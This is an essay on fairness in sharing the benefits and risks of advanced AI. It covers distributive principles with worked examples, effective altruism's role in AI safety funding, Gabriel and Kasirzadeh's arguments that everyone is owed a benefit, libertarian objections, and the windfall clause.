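# Fairness in sharing the benefits and risks of advanced AI, and the role of altruistic movements

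## What is being shared, among whom, and who the altruists are

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence that can do most economically valuable work, or enough of it to transform whole economies. It could make the world much richer, but it could also put people out of work and strengthen whoever controls it. Some of the people who build it fear that it could also create an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The question of fairness is who should gain from advanced AI and who should bear its risks. A fair division of benefits and burdens must be one that its defenders could justify to each person who lives with it, so a good overall result is not enough.

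Governments and companies will decide most of how the benefits and risks of advanced AI are shared. Organised altruists try to influence them, and one movement, effective altruism, funded and staffed much of the early work on AI's dangers.

### What there is to divide, and among whom

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* sets out how principles of distributive justice differ in what they divide, among whom, and on what basis. With AI, even what is being divided needs careful definition, because people use "the benefits of AI" to mean several different goods.

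Income is the most familiar thing being shared. It includes wages and whatever governments or companies pay to people who have lost their jobs to AI. Ownership means holding shares in an AI company, directly or through a public fund. It gives people a claim on the company's profits that does not depend on next year's budget, and sometimes a vote. Access means being able to use the systems at all. Two billion people still lack an internet connection (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026, *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*), so a free chatbot does nothing for them directly. Political power is the say that people have over how companies build AI and how governments regulate it. Exposure to risk is also shared, as a burden.

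A society can share one of these widely and concentrate another among a few people. For example, a country could pay every resident a generous dividend and leave all the decisions about the technology to a handful of executives. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone should benefit materially from advanced technology. They distinguish this from a right to a say in governance and from measures to control the risks, although they think both of those probably matter too.

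If profits go to the wrong people, later taxes can correct some of that, but nobody can compensate the victims of an extinction. Risks also differ in whom they affect. Automation affects particular occupations and towns, while a catastrophic accident could affect everyone, including people in countries that have no AI industry and would have received little of the profit.

The choice of group can decide the result, and philosophers writing in English have mostly asked how one society should divide what its own economy produces. A dividend for American citizens might narrow the gap between rich and poor Americans while widening the gap between the United States and Malawi. According to the World Bank figure that Gabriel and Kasirzadeh use, one person in ten lives on the equivalent of less than $3 a day, and a scheme limited to a rich country would miss nearly all of them. People's stakes also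 differ by age. A ten-year delay to a medical advance would harm a seventy-year-old more than a twenty-year-old, but the younger person has more working life to lose to automation and more years in which a catastrophe could strike.

The philosopher Derek Parfit argues in *Equality or Priority?* that how widely egalitarians should compare people depends on why they object to inequality. Those who think inequality is bad in itself have little reason to limit the comparison to one country or period. On their view, it is bad even that Stone Age hunter-gatherers were worse off than people are now. Those who object to inequality as an injustice, and who think an injustice needs a wrongdoer, can compare only people whose institutions deal with one another. Two egalitarians may therefore agree about equality within their own country but disagree about whether an AI company in California owes anything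 to a farmer in Niger.

### Four principles and one example

Utilitarians rank outcomes by total well-being, regardless of who has it. Prioritarians also add up well-being, but give a gain more weight the worse off its recipient is. Egalitarians care how people stand relative to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2002) broadly defines an egalitarian as someone who favours equality of some sort, which here means equality in how well people's lives go. Believers in sufficiency want everyone to have enough. Harry Frankfurt, the philosopher most associated with that view, thought that once everyone has enough, it does not matter morally whether some have more.

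Priority and equality are easy to confuse because both favour helping the poor. Parfit distinguished them with a comparison to altitude. People high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, and they would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. Similarly, a prioritarian gives weight to a poor person's gain because of how badly off that person is in absolute terms, whether or not anyone else is richer. For an egalitarian, it matters that others are richer.

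The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) expresses the difference between utilitarians and prioritarians with two formulas. If *w* stands for a person's lifetime well-being, utilitarians score an outcome as *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ. Prioritarians score it as *g*(*w*₁) + *g*(*w*₂) + … + *g*(*w*ₙ), where *g* is a function that always rises but flattens as well-being increases. This gives priority to people who are worse off, because raising someone's well-being from 5 to 6 adds more to the score than raising it from 50 to 51.

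Suppose a world has two groups of equal size, one rich and one poor. Each rich person starts with 50 units of well-being and each poor person with 5. Policy A lets AI grow quickly and leaves most of the gains with its owners, adding 100 units for each rich person and 10 for each poor person. Policy B shares the gains more widely but produces less growth, adding 60 units for each rich person and 20 for each poor person.

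| | Rich group | Poor group | Total | Gap | Sum of square roots | Sum of natural logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 5 | 55 | 45 | 9.3 | 5.52 |
| Policy A | 150 | 15 | 165 | 135 | 16.1 | 7.72 |
| Policy B | 110 | 25 | 135 | 85 | 15.5 | 7.92 |

A utilitarian picks A because its total is 165 units, compared with 135 for B. An egalitarian who looks at the gap between groups prefers B, where the gap is 85 units rather than 135. Someone who compares only the worst-off group also prefers B, which leaves that group with 25 units rather than 15. If "enough" means 20 units, a believer in sufficiency picks B too, because everyone has enough under B, while half the population falls short under A.

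Some of these verdicts are less firm than they look. Both policies widen the gap, so a person who cared only about the gap would have to reject both and leave everyone worse off. Parfit called this the Levelling Down Objection. Most egalitarians avoid the practical conclusion by also caring about total well-being, but Parfit observed that they then have no principled way to decide how much weight to give each value. The verdicts also depend on how inequality is measured. The rich start with ten times as much well-being as the poor. Policy A keeps that ratio and B cuts it to 4.4 to one, so an egalitarian who measures inequality by ratios can regard B as an improvement on the present.

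Which policy the sufficiency principle favours depends on where the line falls. If the line is at 12 units, both policies clear it, and the version of the principle that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy formalises then favours A because its total is higher. If the line is above 15 units, the same version favours B however large A's gains to the rich become, because it gives people below the line absolute priority over people above it. That is hard to accept if the line is somewhat arbitrary, as it probably is.

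Prioritarians can disagree about which policy is better because they can use different weighting functions. With square roots, A comes out ahead, 16.1 to 15.5, but with logarithms B does, 7.92 to 7.72. B gives each rich person 40 fewer units than A and each poor person 10 more, so it is better only if a unit for the poor counts, on average over that range, more than four times as much as a unit for the rich. It counts about 2.6 times as much with square roots and about 6.6 times as much with logarithms. A is still slightly ahead with cube roots, but B is slightly ahead with fourth roots.

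Believing that the worse off should come first does not settle which policy to choose. The encyclopedia describes prioritarianism as a family of rankings, one for each weighting function. Some are close to utilitarianism, while others place a small gain to the poor above almost any gain to the rich. Someone who calls an AI policy unfair because it neglects the worst off still has to say roughly how much more their gains should count. In this example the dividing line is four to one, and a thoughtful person could land on either side of it.

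The example also makes two assumptions that favour A. The first is that benefits are measured in well-being. Parfit insists that the units stand for equal benefits, not equal sums of money. The extra money that gives a rich person one more unit would usually give a poor person many, so a utilitarian can favour a good deal of redistribution without giving priority to the poor. The second assumption is that the groups are the same size. If the poor outnumbered the rich by more than four to one, B would produce the higher total even without priority weighting. For a technology whose profits may go to a small number of shareholders, this second assumption looks too favourable to policy A.

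### People who do not exist yet

The discussion so far assumes that the same people will exist whichever policy is chosen. The encyclopedia's rival principles apply to that case, and it covers changing populations as a separate problem. Decisions about AI can change the population drastically, since human extinction would prevent every later generation from existing. Philosophers disagree about whether that loss counts in addition to the deaths of people now alive.

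People who hold a person-affecting view judge a policy by its effects on particular people. The view takes several forms, and the one that matters most for AI policy counts only people who exist now, giving no weight to how many come to exist later. On the impersonal view, possible future lives also count, whoever they belong to. If a safety measure cuts the chance of extinction by one percentage point and eight billion people are alive, it saves 80 million of them in expectation (1% of eight billion). Someone with the person-affecting view counts only those 80 million. If 80 billion more people would live in later centuries, someone with the impersonal view adds another 800 million.

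*This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) describes longtermists as holding that protecting future generations from catastrophe should be a top priority. More generally, longtermists treat improving the long-term future as a key moral aim, and strong longtermists treat it as the overriding one. The impersonal view gives them one of their main reasons, because the future could contain so many people, but a person can hold longtermism or the impersonal view without the other. For example, someone can care a great deal about how well people live in 2300 and have no opinion on whether there should be more of them.

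### Effective altruism, from bednets to AI

Effective altruists use evidence and reasoning to try to find the ways of doing the most good, and they began with poverty. In 2009 Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who admired the work of the ethicist Peter Singer, decided to give a large part of his salary to effective charities. That November, Ord, Bernadette Young and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income. The organisation's *Our history* reports 64 members after a year, with pledges worth $21 million, and at a later date 10,797 members who had given more than $307 million. The Centre for Effective Altruism was founded in 2011 as an umbrella organisation for Giving What We Can and the careers adviser 80,000 Hours.

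The movement's founders wanted donors to compare causes by results, such as lives saved per dollar. Some of the movement applied the same comparison to future dangers and ranked AI near the top. In August 2015 Open Philanthropy, a funder with close links to the movement, gave $1,186,000 to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial". The grant record, Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute*, describes it alongside a $10 million programme that Elon Musk had funded.

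Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority the next year. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2016, Holden Karnofsky explained why, using the funder's three tests of how much a problem matters, how few others work on it, and whether more work would help. Karnofsky estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that AI as consequential as the industrial revolution would arrive within twenty years. Karnofsky ranked misuse by people seeking power and accidents with badly specified goals as the top risks, and was "tentatively less likely" to work on inequality and lost jobs from automation, expecting those harms to develop gradually, to be less extreme, and to attract more attention from others.

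That ranking matters for fairness because it put dangers that threaten everyone ahead of burdens that fall on some. It was based on scale and neglect, not on a judgement that inequality is unimportant. Karnofsky added that the ranking could easily change, and to some extent it has. In June 2026 the same funder, now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals on how AI will affect health and well-being, particularly for people in low- and middle-income countries. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) gives the expected budget as $10–30 million. By contrast, EA Funds, another of the movement's grant-makers, announced in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* that it would close its Long-Term Future Fund. The replacement would concentrate on AI safety and governance, with only a small minority of grants for AI issues other than catastrophic risk.

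The effective altruism movement grew steadily until 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, then the best-known effective altruist, was later found guilty of fraud. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a 2024 survey in which 75 per cent of members were white, about 69 per cent were male and the average age was 32, so the membership is not representative of the public. Many effective altruists work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often on safety.

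The overlap between effective altruism and AI safety has shrunk as the field of AI safety has grown, though critics and supporters alike sometimes treat the two as the same thing. The overlap was heavy in 2016, when, according to Karnofsky, most of the few organisations working on AI risk had connections to the movement. Even then the field had other backers, and *Timeline of AI safety* lists Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking among the people who brought it wider attention in the mid-2010s. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (2026), Abi Olvera, a member of the movement who has worked on AI policy, reports that many newcomers join because they worry about AI and have no interest in the wider movement, and thinks AI safety "is becoming a separate movement".

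Effective altruism also extends beyond AI. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told the news agency AFP that AI safety now gets the most emphasis but that global health and development has for many years received much more money. The report, eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), gives no figures, and Robinson has an interest in presenting the movement as broad. Olvera offers some support for his account, citing an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell of about 340,000 lives saved, mostly of young children in poor countries.

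Many other people act, give and lobby mainly for the good of strangers. Development charities help people who are poor now, and some distribute bednets funded by effective altruists. Digital-rights groups defend people against surveillance, censorship and unfair automated decisions. Churches run schools and clinics and speak on work, poverty and human dignity; Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite a 2026 text by Pope Leo XIV alongside secular philosophers on the moral basis of human rights. Most of these groups start with a commitment to particular people or rights and then look for the best way to honour it. Effective altruists leave the choice of cause open for longer, and will in principle switch from one group of beneficiaries to another if they estimate that doing so would do more good. This willingness led part of the movement to shift from malaria to AI, and it might reasonably alarm a charity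 that has promised to support a village for twenty years.

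## The view that everyone is owed a benefit from advanced AI

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, two researchers at Google DeepMind who write in a personal capacity, argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from the invention and use of advanced technology, including AI. Charities and altruistic movements mostly give because their members choose to, but on this view people are owed a share of the gains. If this view is right, a farmer in Niger who gets nothing from AI has a complaint against the people who control it.

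### What the claim covers

On this view, even people who did nothing to build advanced AI are owed a benefit from it. The benefit must be real, such as a service they can use or money that reaches them, and not just a theoretical opportunity. The view applies only to technologies that transform many parts of life and could create enormous value, so it might not cover AI if AI turned out to lack either property.

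Gabriel and Kasirzadeh take no side on which institutions should deliver the benefits, and they set aside who governs AI and how to control its risks. Benefits could come through free products, public services or a fund that pays out AI profits. In some cases ordinary sales would be enough, as long as prices did not exclude many people.

Their case begins with two inventions. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps, which could save mothers and babies in difficult births. The family kept the design secret for more than three generations. Doctors elsewhere had nothing like it until 1723, when the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn published a similar device he had invented independently. In 1959 Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, invented the three-point seat belt. Volvo let other manufacturers use the patent for free, and the belt has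 since saved an estimated 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

The comparison makes hoarding look terrible, but it understates the cost of sharing AI. Volvo gave up royalties, while other carmakers paid to fit the belts. An AI company that serves a billion people for free has to pay for the computing. The comparison also doesn't explain why a stranger in labour had a claim on the Chamberlens' invention, even if we readily agree that they did something bad. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh offer five reasons for such a claim.

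### Human rights and beneficence

The first premise of the human rights argument is that everyone has a right to the essentials of a minimally decent life, such as food, health care, schooling and shelter. The second is that some technologies are necessary to secure those essentials, or are at least the best feasible way to secure them. The conclusion is that people who need such a technology have a claim to it that can override its owner's right to exclusive control.

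Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, provides a more direct basis. It gives everyone the right to "share in scientific advancement and its benefits". Latin American delegates championed the provision because they thought countries needed access to science to develop. Read literally, this right extends beyond basic needs. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh nevertheless rely on a narrower idea of human rights, centred on what people need for a decent life. This makes their argument easier to accept, but it gives nobody a further claim once everyone has the essentials. Article 27 also protects the "moral and material interests" of authors in their scientific work, so an inventor can appeal to it too.

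Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that most ordinary uses of AI are not yet necessary to secure anyone's rights, although AI can help forecast floods or coordinate emergency relief. They think this could change if AI transforms as much of life as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and if a right can support a claim to technology that is important but not strictly necessary for securing it. The standard of health or education that counts as decent rises as technology improves, so better AI could expand what people have a right to.

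One objection is that states, not technology companies, have the duty to fulfil human rights. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that when states fail, the duty passes to whoever is most able to help, which may well be the companies that control a vital technology. The reply is convincing for emergencies, but it implies that a company would owe much less, perhaps nothing, if governments did their part.

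The beneficence argument applies even when no one is in need. Act consequentialists believe that people must always do whatever has the best overall results, so a developer who could improve billions of lives would have to do it. Many people reject that theory as too demanding, so a milder version of the argument rests on the premise that someone who can do something extraordinarily good with little sacrifice ought to do it. It covers any benefit that technology can bring, with no upper limit.

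But advanced AI costs a great deal to build and run. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that the cost should be compared with the gain to humanity, which could be so large that even huge sums would be small beside it. This changes the premise, because a purely relative test of cost also requires people to give up half their income whenever strangers would gain much more from it. Almost everyone agrees that a passer-by should ruin a pair of shoes to save a drowning child, but far fewer agree to that. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that some philosophers always count the absolute cost, and reply that morality can sometimes require substantial sacrifices. That is true, but a premise that requires them no longer has the wide agreement that made the milder version attractive.

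A duty to do good also does not necessarily require benefiting everyone. A developer with a fixed sum to give away would usually do the most good by spending it on the poorest people, in which case most people in rich countries might get nothing.

### The luck of birthplace

A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before the age of five as a child born in a high-income country. Nobody chooses where they are born, and luck egalitarians think it unfair that some people are worse off than others through no fault of their own. Access to technology greatly affects people's prospects, so Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude that those with good luck should use it to help those without. This argument applies whatever caused the inequality, and it still applies after basic needs are met, for as long as birthplace leaves some people with worse prospects than others.

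Critics can ask why fairness should require sharing technology when giving cash might work better. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that past technologies such as electricity and the steam engine shaped opportunities across the world, and that large transfers of money between countries are not happening anyway.

A deeper objection is that unfair luck may not create a duty at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) gives an example in which the whole world has become just, and then the island of Atlantis rises from the sea. Its people each own a few diamonds, which make them much richer than the average person elsewhere. A strict egalitarian has to say that they owe some of their diamonds to the rest of the world, although they have never harmed or even met anyone outside the island. Many people find this hard to believe.

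A thought experiment by the philosopher Simon Caney supports the opposite view. Two societies know about each other but have no contact, and one is prosperous while the other is extremely poor. Two people, one in each society, have the same abilities and needs and work equally hard. Caney sees no fair basis for the person in the prosperous society to claim to deserve more. But his poor society is destitute, and the Atlantis story doesn't require anyone to be. Someone who agrees with Caney about his case and with the critics about Atlantis may object to poverty more than to inequality. That person has a reason to share AI's benefits with the poor, but the reason weakens as the poor become better off.

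### The common stock of knowledge

Modern AI depends on ideas that its builders inherited, including the binary logic of Leibniz and Boole, and on the work of people alive today. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh draw two arguments from this. The first is that science is a centuries-old shared practice whose members take from a common pool of knowledge and should add to it in return. The second is that today's contributors deserve something back, and wages and taxes may not repay them fairly. These contributors include miners who dig the minerals for computer hardware, teachers who train the workforce, and taxpayers who fund universities and power grids.

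The best-known objection to such arguments comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick rejected a "principle of fairness" that other philosophers had defended, which holds that when people restrain their own liberty in a cooperative scheme that benefits everyone, those who accept the benefits owe them similar restraint. He also denied that people may enforce every obligation that others owe them. The Mises Institute's *Nozick on Our Debt to Society* quotes his main example. A neighbourhood sets up a public address system, and you and the 364 other adults are each assigned a day to play records and tell stories. You have listened for 138 days when your turn comes. Nozick thought you had no obligation to take it, even if you had enjoyed the broadcasts. By the same reasoning, an AI company would owe nothing for benefiting from Leibniz's work on binary arithmetic, which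 it never asked him to do.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI companies do much more than overhear. They gather public knowledge on an industrial scale, train their systems on it and sell the results. Such a company resembles a neighbour who records every broadcast and sells the recordings, and it seems reasonable to expect that neighbour to give something back. They also point out that Nozick was asking what people may enforce. A company might have a duty to share even if no government could rightly force it to, but a duty of that kind would not justify a tax.

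The argument is harder to extend to everyone, because young children and the inhabitants of remote islands have contributed little or nothing to AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that a strictly universal claim may need a further premise, for instance that humanity owns the earth's natural resources in common. Without such a premise, they say, the best practical course is still to make sure that everyone benefits, because nobody can trace each person's contribution. This seems right as a rule of thumb, but it includes some people only because excluding them would be too difficult. Basing the claim on contribution also suggests unequal shares, since some people plainly contributed more than others.

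Researchers who base claims to a benefit on contribution often propose narrower schemes. In *The Principle of Shared Utilization of Benefits*, Vargas-Machado and Roncancio Bedoya (2025) want to extend to AI a principle that already governs genetic resources. Under this principle, communities that supply research material receive a share of the benefits. They are mainly concerned with communities in poorer countries that provide data without reward.

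### World trade and the limits of justice between countries

The fifth argument concerns the rules of the world economy. Philosophers commonly think that a country must justify its economic system to its citizens, because they cooperate in it, the state forces them to obey its rules, and it shapes their lives whether they like it or not. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say that the global economy has the same features and falls short of even modest standards of justice. About 650 million people are hungry, and trade rules often shelter industries in rich countries while exposing those in poor ones. International law also lets whoever seizes power in a country sell its natural resources. Technology companies benefit from this system and can offset some of its injustice, so they should share what they make.

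On this view, everyone who lives under unjust global rules has a claim to benefit from advanced AI, and today that includes nearly all of humanity. How long the claim lasts depends on what justice between countries requires. If justice requires equality of opportunity, the claim could last a very long time, but if it requires only a decent minimum, the claim ends once that minimum is met.

Philosophers dispute how far the global economy is to blame for poverty. Thomas Pogge holds that rich countries cause much of it by imposing harmful rules. Mathias Risse replies that most people throughout history were desperately poor, so compared with the past, contact between rich and poor countries may have made the poor better off. Pogge answers that the right comparison is with a feasible set of rules that would produce much less poverty. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, bad rules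 also have a more obvious remedy. If the World Trade Organization treats poor countries unfairly, it should stop, but it is less clear that an AI company should compensate those countries.

John Rawls, whose work has shaped most of this debate, would have rejected the argument at an earlier step. He thought inequalities of income and wealth within a country were just only if they benefited the worst off, but he did not apply that test between countries. In his view, well-governed countries had a duty to help societies too poor or too badly organised to govern themselves decently, and the duty ended once those societies could do so, however large the remaining gap in wealth. Rawls believed that a country's prosperity depended mainly on its political culture and institutions. If two decently governed countries had made different choices about saving and education, he thought that asking the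 richer one to compensate the poorer would disrespect the decisions of both.

Nagel (2005), in *The Problem of Global Justice*, argued that people in different countries owe one another humanitarian help but not economic justice. In his view, citizens can demand that their state justify the inequalities its laws produce because it forces them to obey those laws and makes them in the citizens' name. No world government does this. *Global Justice and Two Kinds of Liberalism* explains that Nagel's humanitarian duties end once basic needs are met and do not depend on how much one person has compared with another.

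Other philosophers, including David Miller, argue that people have special duties to members of their own nation, because people flourish in particular communities and those communities need their members' support. An American senator who held this view might want the taxes on American AI companies to pay for retraining American workers before any of the money went abroad. Miller accepts some duties to foreigners, but thinks they are weaker.

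Critics of Rawls and Nagel have mostly replied that coercion also happens across borders. Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel say that a country cannot realistically leave the World Trade Organization, because it would lose access to world markets. Arash Abizadeh points out that states use force against foreigners whenever they police their borders. These are good examples of coercion, but it does not follow that every kind of coercion creates a duty to share wealth. A state that turns someone away at its border may owe that person a justification without owing them a share of its wealth.

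If Rawls and Nagel are right, the human rights argument is almost unaffected, because they accept duties to relieve extreme need, but the birthplace and world economy arguments lose most of their force once that need is met. The dispute therefore matters less for people who are hungry than for people who are poor but not desperate. It would matter more if AI made some countries extremely rich while others stayed comfortable.

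AI could also weaken Rawls's own reasons for his view, which is most plausible when countries become rich through good institutions and sensible policies. If national wealth came to depend on which few countries hosted the leading AI companies, a well-governed country could fall far behind for reasons mostly unrelated to its choices. Rawls also objected to inequality between countries when it stopped them from dealing with one another as equals, for example in negotiating treaties. A country that depended on a rival for the AI that ran its hospitals and its army would negotiate from a weak position. These possibilities give Rawls's followers a reason to reconsider his view, though they don't show that he would have endorsed a universal claim to AI's benefits.

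### The case for owners and inventors

Libertarians object to all five arguments, including the ones that apply within a single country. On Nozick's view, people who acquire property justly and trade it freely are entitled to the results, and no pattern of distribution can override that. An AI company has bought its chips, paid its engineers and sold its services to willing customers. The miners and teachers have already received the pay they agreed to. Libertarians can defend even the Chamberlens, who helped the mothers they treated and made no mother worse off than she would have been if they had never invented the forceps. Anyone who calls them unjust must explain why inventing something useful creates a duty that people who invent nothing do not have.

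Nozick saw some value in sharing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, his later work described several layers of ethics and allowed society to enforce only the first, respect for people's negative rights, such as the right not to be attacked or robbed. A libertarian can therefore admire a company that pledges its profits to the poor while opposing a law that would force it to do so.

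Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that property affects everyone. When a company owns an invention, billions of people acquire a duty not to copy it, which they never agreed to. A libertarian has to explain how one company's work could impose that duty on them. This argument is strong against exclusive rights in ideas, since a patent stops people from using their own materials in ways that take nothing away from the inventor. It is weaker against owning a data centre, because only a limited number of people can use one at once. Libertarians also face a problem with how AI is trained. If companies used work that they had no right to use, then under Nozick's principles, the owners of that work could demand redress.

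A more practical objection is that inventors need a reward. If developers expect to give up most of their profits, they and their investors may build less, and the delay would also hurt the poor people the sharing was meant to help. Some libertarians go further and predict that secure property rights and free trade would reduce world poverty more than redistribution would. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that inventors should get a fair return, partly because research has to continue, and reject only the claim to exclusive benefit. That concession is sensible, but it allows very different divisions of profit. A company that kept 95 per cent of its profits and one that kept 40 per cent could both claim to have shared the benefits and kept a fair return.

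### What counts as a benefit

People who want everyone to benefit also need a way to tell whether someone has. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the capabilities approach, which assesses what people are really able to do and be. It distinguishes functionings, the things people achieve, from capabilities, the achievements open to them. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (Ratti and Graves, 2025) gives a standard example: a person who fasts and a person who starves both go without food, but only the one who fasts could choose to eat.

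Whether a resource gives someone a capability depends on conversion factors. A bicycle greatly extends what a person can do in the Netherlands, which has cycle paths, but does very little in a desert. These factors can also be personal, such as being able to read, or social, such as a local belief that girls should leave school early. Two people with the same free AI tutor may therefore benefit very differently. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh come close to this approach when they say that a benefit must be something a person is in a position to experience.

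London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, add that AI gives people meaningful benefit only if it helps them advance their own life plans while respecting their basic rights. They contrast such benefit with deception, exploitation and domination. If a government gave every household an AI assistant and used it to watch them, the assistant would not count simply as a benefit by this standard.

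The approach also counts burdens, which are easy to miss in a debate about sharing gains. Sahebi and Formosa (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice*, apply Nussbaum's list of ten central capabilities, which includes life, bodily health and control over one's environment. They describe dangerous mining for the minerals in AI hardware, and low-paid workers who label disturbing material to train AI systems. They also describe how some people miss out on AI's benefits. More than half of online content is in English, although people speak over 7,000 languages, and a 2023 study found that ChatGPT translated French and Chinese better than Javanese. They conclude that AI puts "downward pressure" on the capabilities of people in poorer countries.

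The individual harms are real, but Sahebi and Formosa do not show that AI leaves poorer countries worse off overall. They chose the cases where injustice seemed clearest and did not weigh them against the benefits. They also admit that some of the harms, especially those of mining, come equally from making phones and fridges. The 2023 study tested a system far weaker than current ones. Nussbaum wants every government to secure a threshold level of each capability, but Ratti and Graves remark that it is not clear where the threshold lies. A claim based on thresholds would also end once people reached them, as the human rights claim does.

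### How much each person is owed

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh rely on their five arguments together and do not think that any one of them proves the universal claim alone. They conclude that in a world like ours everyone is owed "something significant". How well the arguments combine depends on the person they are applied to, such as a subsistence farmer in Malawi or a well-paid dentist in Zurich.

| Argument | Farmer in Malawi | Dentist in Zurich | What would increase the amount |
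|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Strong claim until basic needs are met | None | More severe need |
| Beneficence | Strong claim | Weak, since the same money does more good elsewhere | A larger gain for a given cost |
| Birthplace | Strong claim while prospects remain worse | None | A wider gap in prospects |
| Common knowledge | Some claim | Some claim, perhaps a larger one | A larger contribution |
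| World economy | Strong claim if global rules are unjust to the farmer | Little or none | Greater injustice |

The farmer has a good case on almost any view, including Nagel's if the need is severe enough. The dentist's case depends mostly on the argument from common knowledge, where it is hardest to show that everybody contributed. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe the birthplace argument as applying to everyone, but a person with excellent prospects seems more likely to owe something under it than to be owed anything. So the five arguments converge strongly on a benefit for people who are badly off, and much less on one for all of humanity. They still make it hard to defend letting AI's owners keep all the benefits, since that would require rejecting all five.

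The five arguments cannot settle how much each person is owed, because they measure different things. Suppose a company had $100 billion to share. If it divided the money equally among eight billion people, each would get $12.50. If it gave the money only to the poorest tenth, each would get $125, which fits the human rights argument much better. Someone who cared about contribution would send more of it to miners, teachers and people whose writing trained the system, many of whom are not poor. A strict egalitarian might say that $100 billion was too little. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh list considerations relevant to the amount, such as the severity of need, the size of the benefit, past contributions and whether governments are doing their share. But they give no weights, and it is hard to see how the five arguments could supply them.

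## Giving the public a share of AI profits

In the third quarter of 2026, the pay and benefits of American employees came to 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income, roughly everything that people and businesses in the country earn. 2026 is on course to be the first year since 1929 in which employees received less than half. Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) quotes an observer who said that labour was not getting the biggest piece of the growing economy. If AI takes over more work, more income will go to whoever owns the AI. That prospect helps explain why a senator, two AI companies and the president suggested in 2026 that the public should get a share of the profits.

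So far there is little evidence that AI has caused the fall in labour's share of income. The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses a different measure, which covers businesses outside farming. On that measure, labour's share fell from 63.9 per cent in early 2000 to 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. GDN Online attributes the long decline to weaker trade unions and globalisation, among other causes. The decline has sped up lately. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) reports that labour's share in the third quarter was 1.6 per cent lower than a year before, about twice the average yearly fall since 2000. But Shopifreaks' *Workers' share of US income falls to a record low of 52.8%* (2026), citing the economist Gregory Daco, attributes the productivity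 gains behind the recent figures mostly to older automation, capital spending and slower hiring by companies that had overhired after the pandemic.

Not all of labour's lost share of income goes to shareholders. ITIF's *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income* reports that wages and salaries rose 68 per cent between early 2015 and early 2026, while rental income rose 92 per cent. Rental income includes an estimate of what homeowners would earn if they let their own homes, so part of the change in labour's share reflects a housing shortage. Because so little of the fall can be traced to AI, the case for sharing AI profits depends mainly on how AI may affect wages later.

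### The windfall clause

In the best-known early proposal, *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) suggested that AI companies make a binding promise, before anyone knew which of them would succeed, to give away part of any extremely large profits. The plan did not need governments. They published it through Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, and their funders included Open Philanthropy and OpenAI. In a talk with the same title, O'Keefe traced the project to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "common good principle", the idea that people should develop advanced AI only for the benefit of all humanity.

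One major worry is that AI might replace workers altogether. The effect on wages depends on how easily businesses can substitute machines for people, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If it is below 1, businesses mostly need machines and people together, and wages rise as automation spreads. If it is above 1, businesses can switch to machines, and labour's share of income shrinks while the owners' share grows.

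The clause would cover windfall profits, meaning annual profits of at least about 1 per cent of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The illustrative rates work like income tax bands, with a token payment before the windfall begins. Suppose a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when the OECD forecasts that the world will produce $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

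| Band of profit, as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in this band | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | None | $0 |

The company would owe $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profit and about $61 for each of the eight billion people alive now. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, only Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, earned enough to owe anything. Apple's profits were about 0.06 per cent of world output, so it would have paid nothing. The Future of Life Institute estimates that even the most profitable company is several hundred billion dollars short of the 1 per cent threshold.

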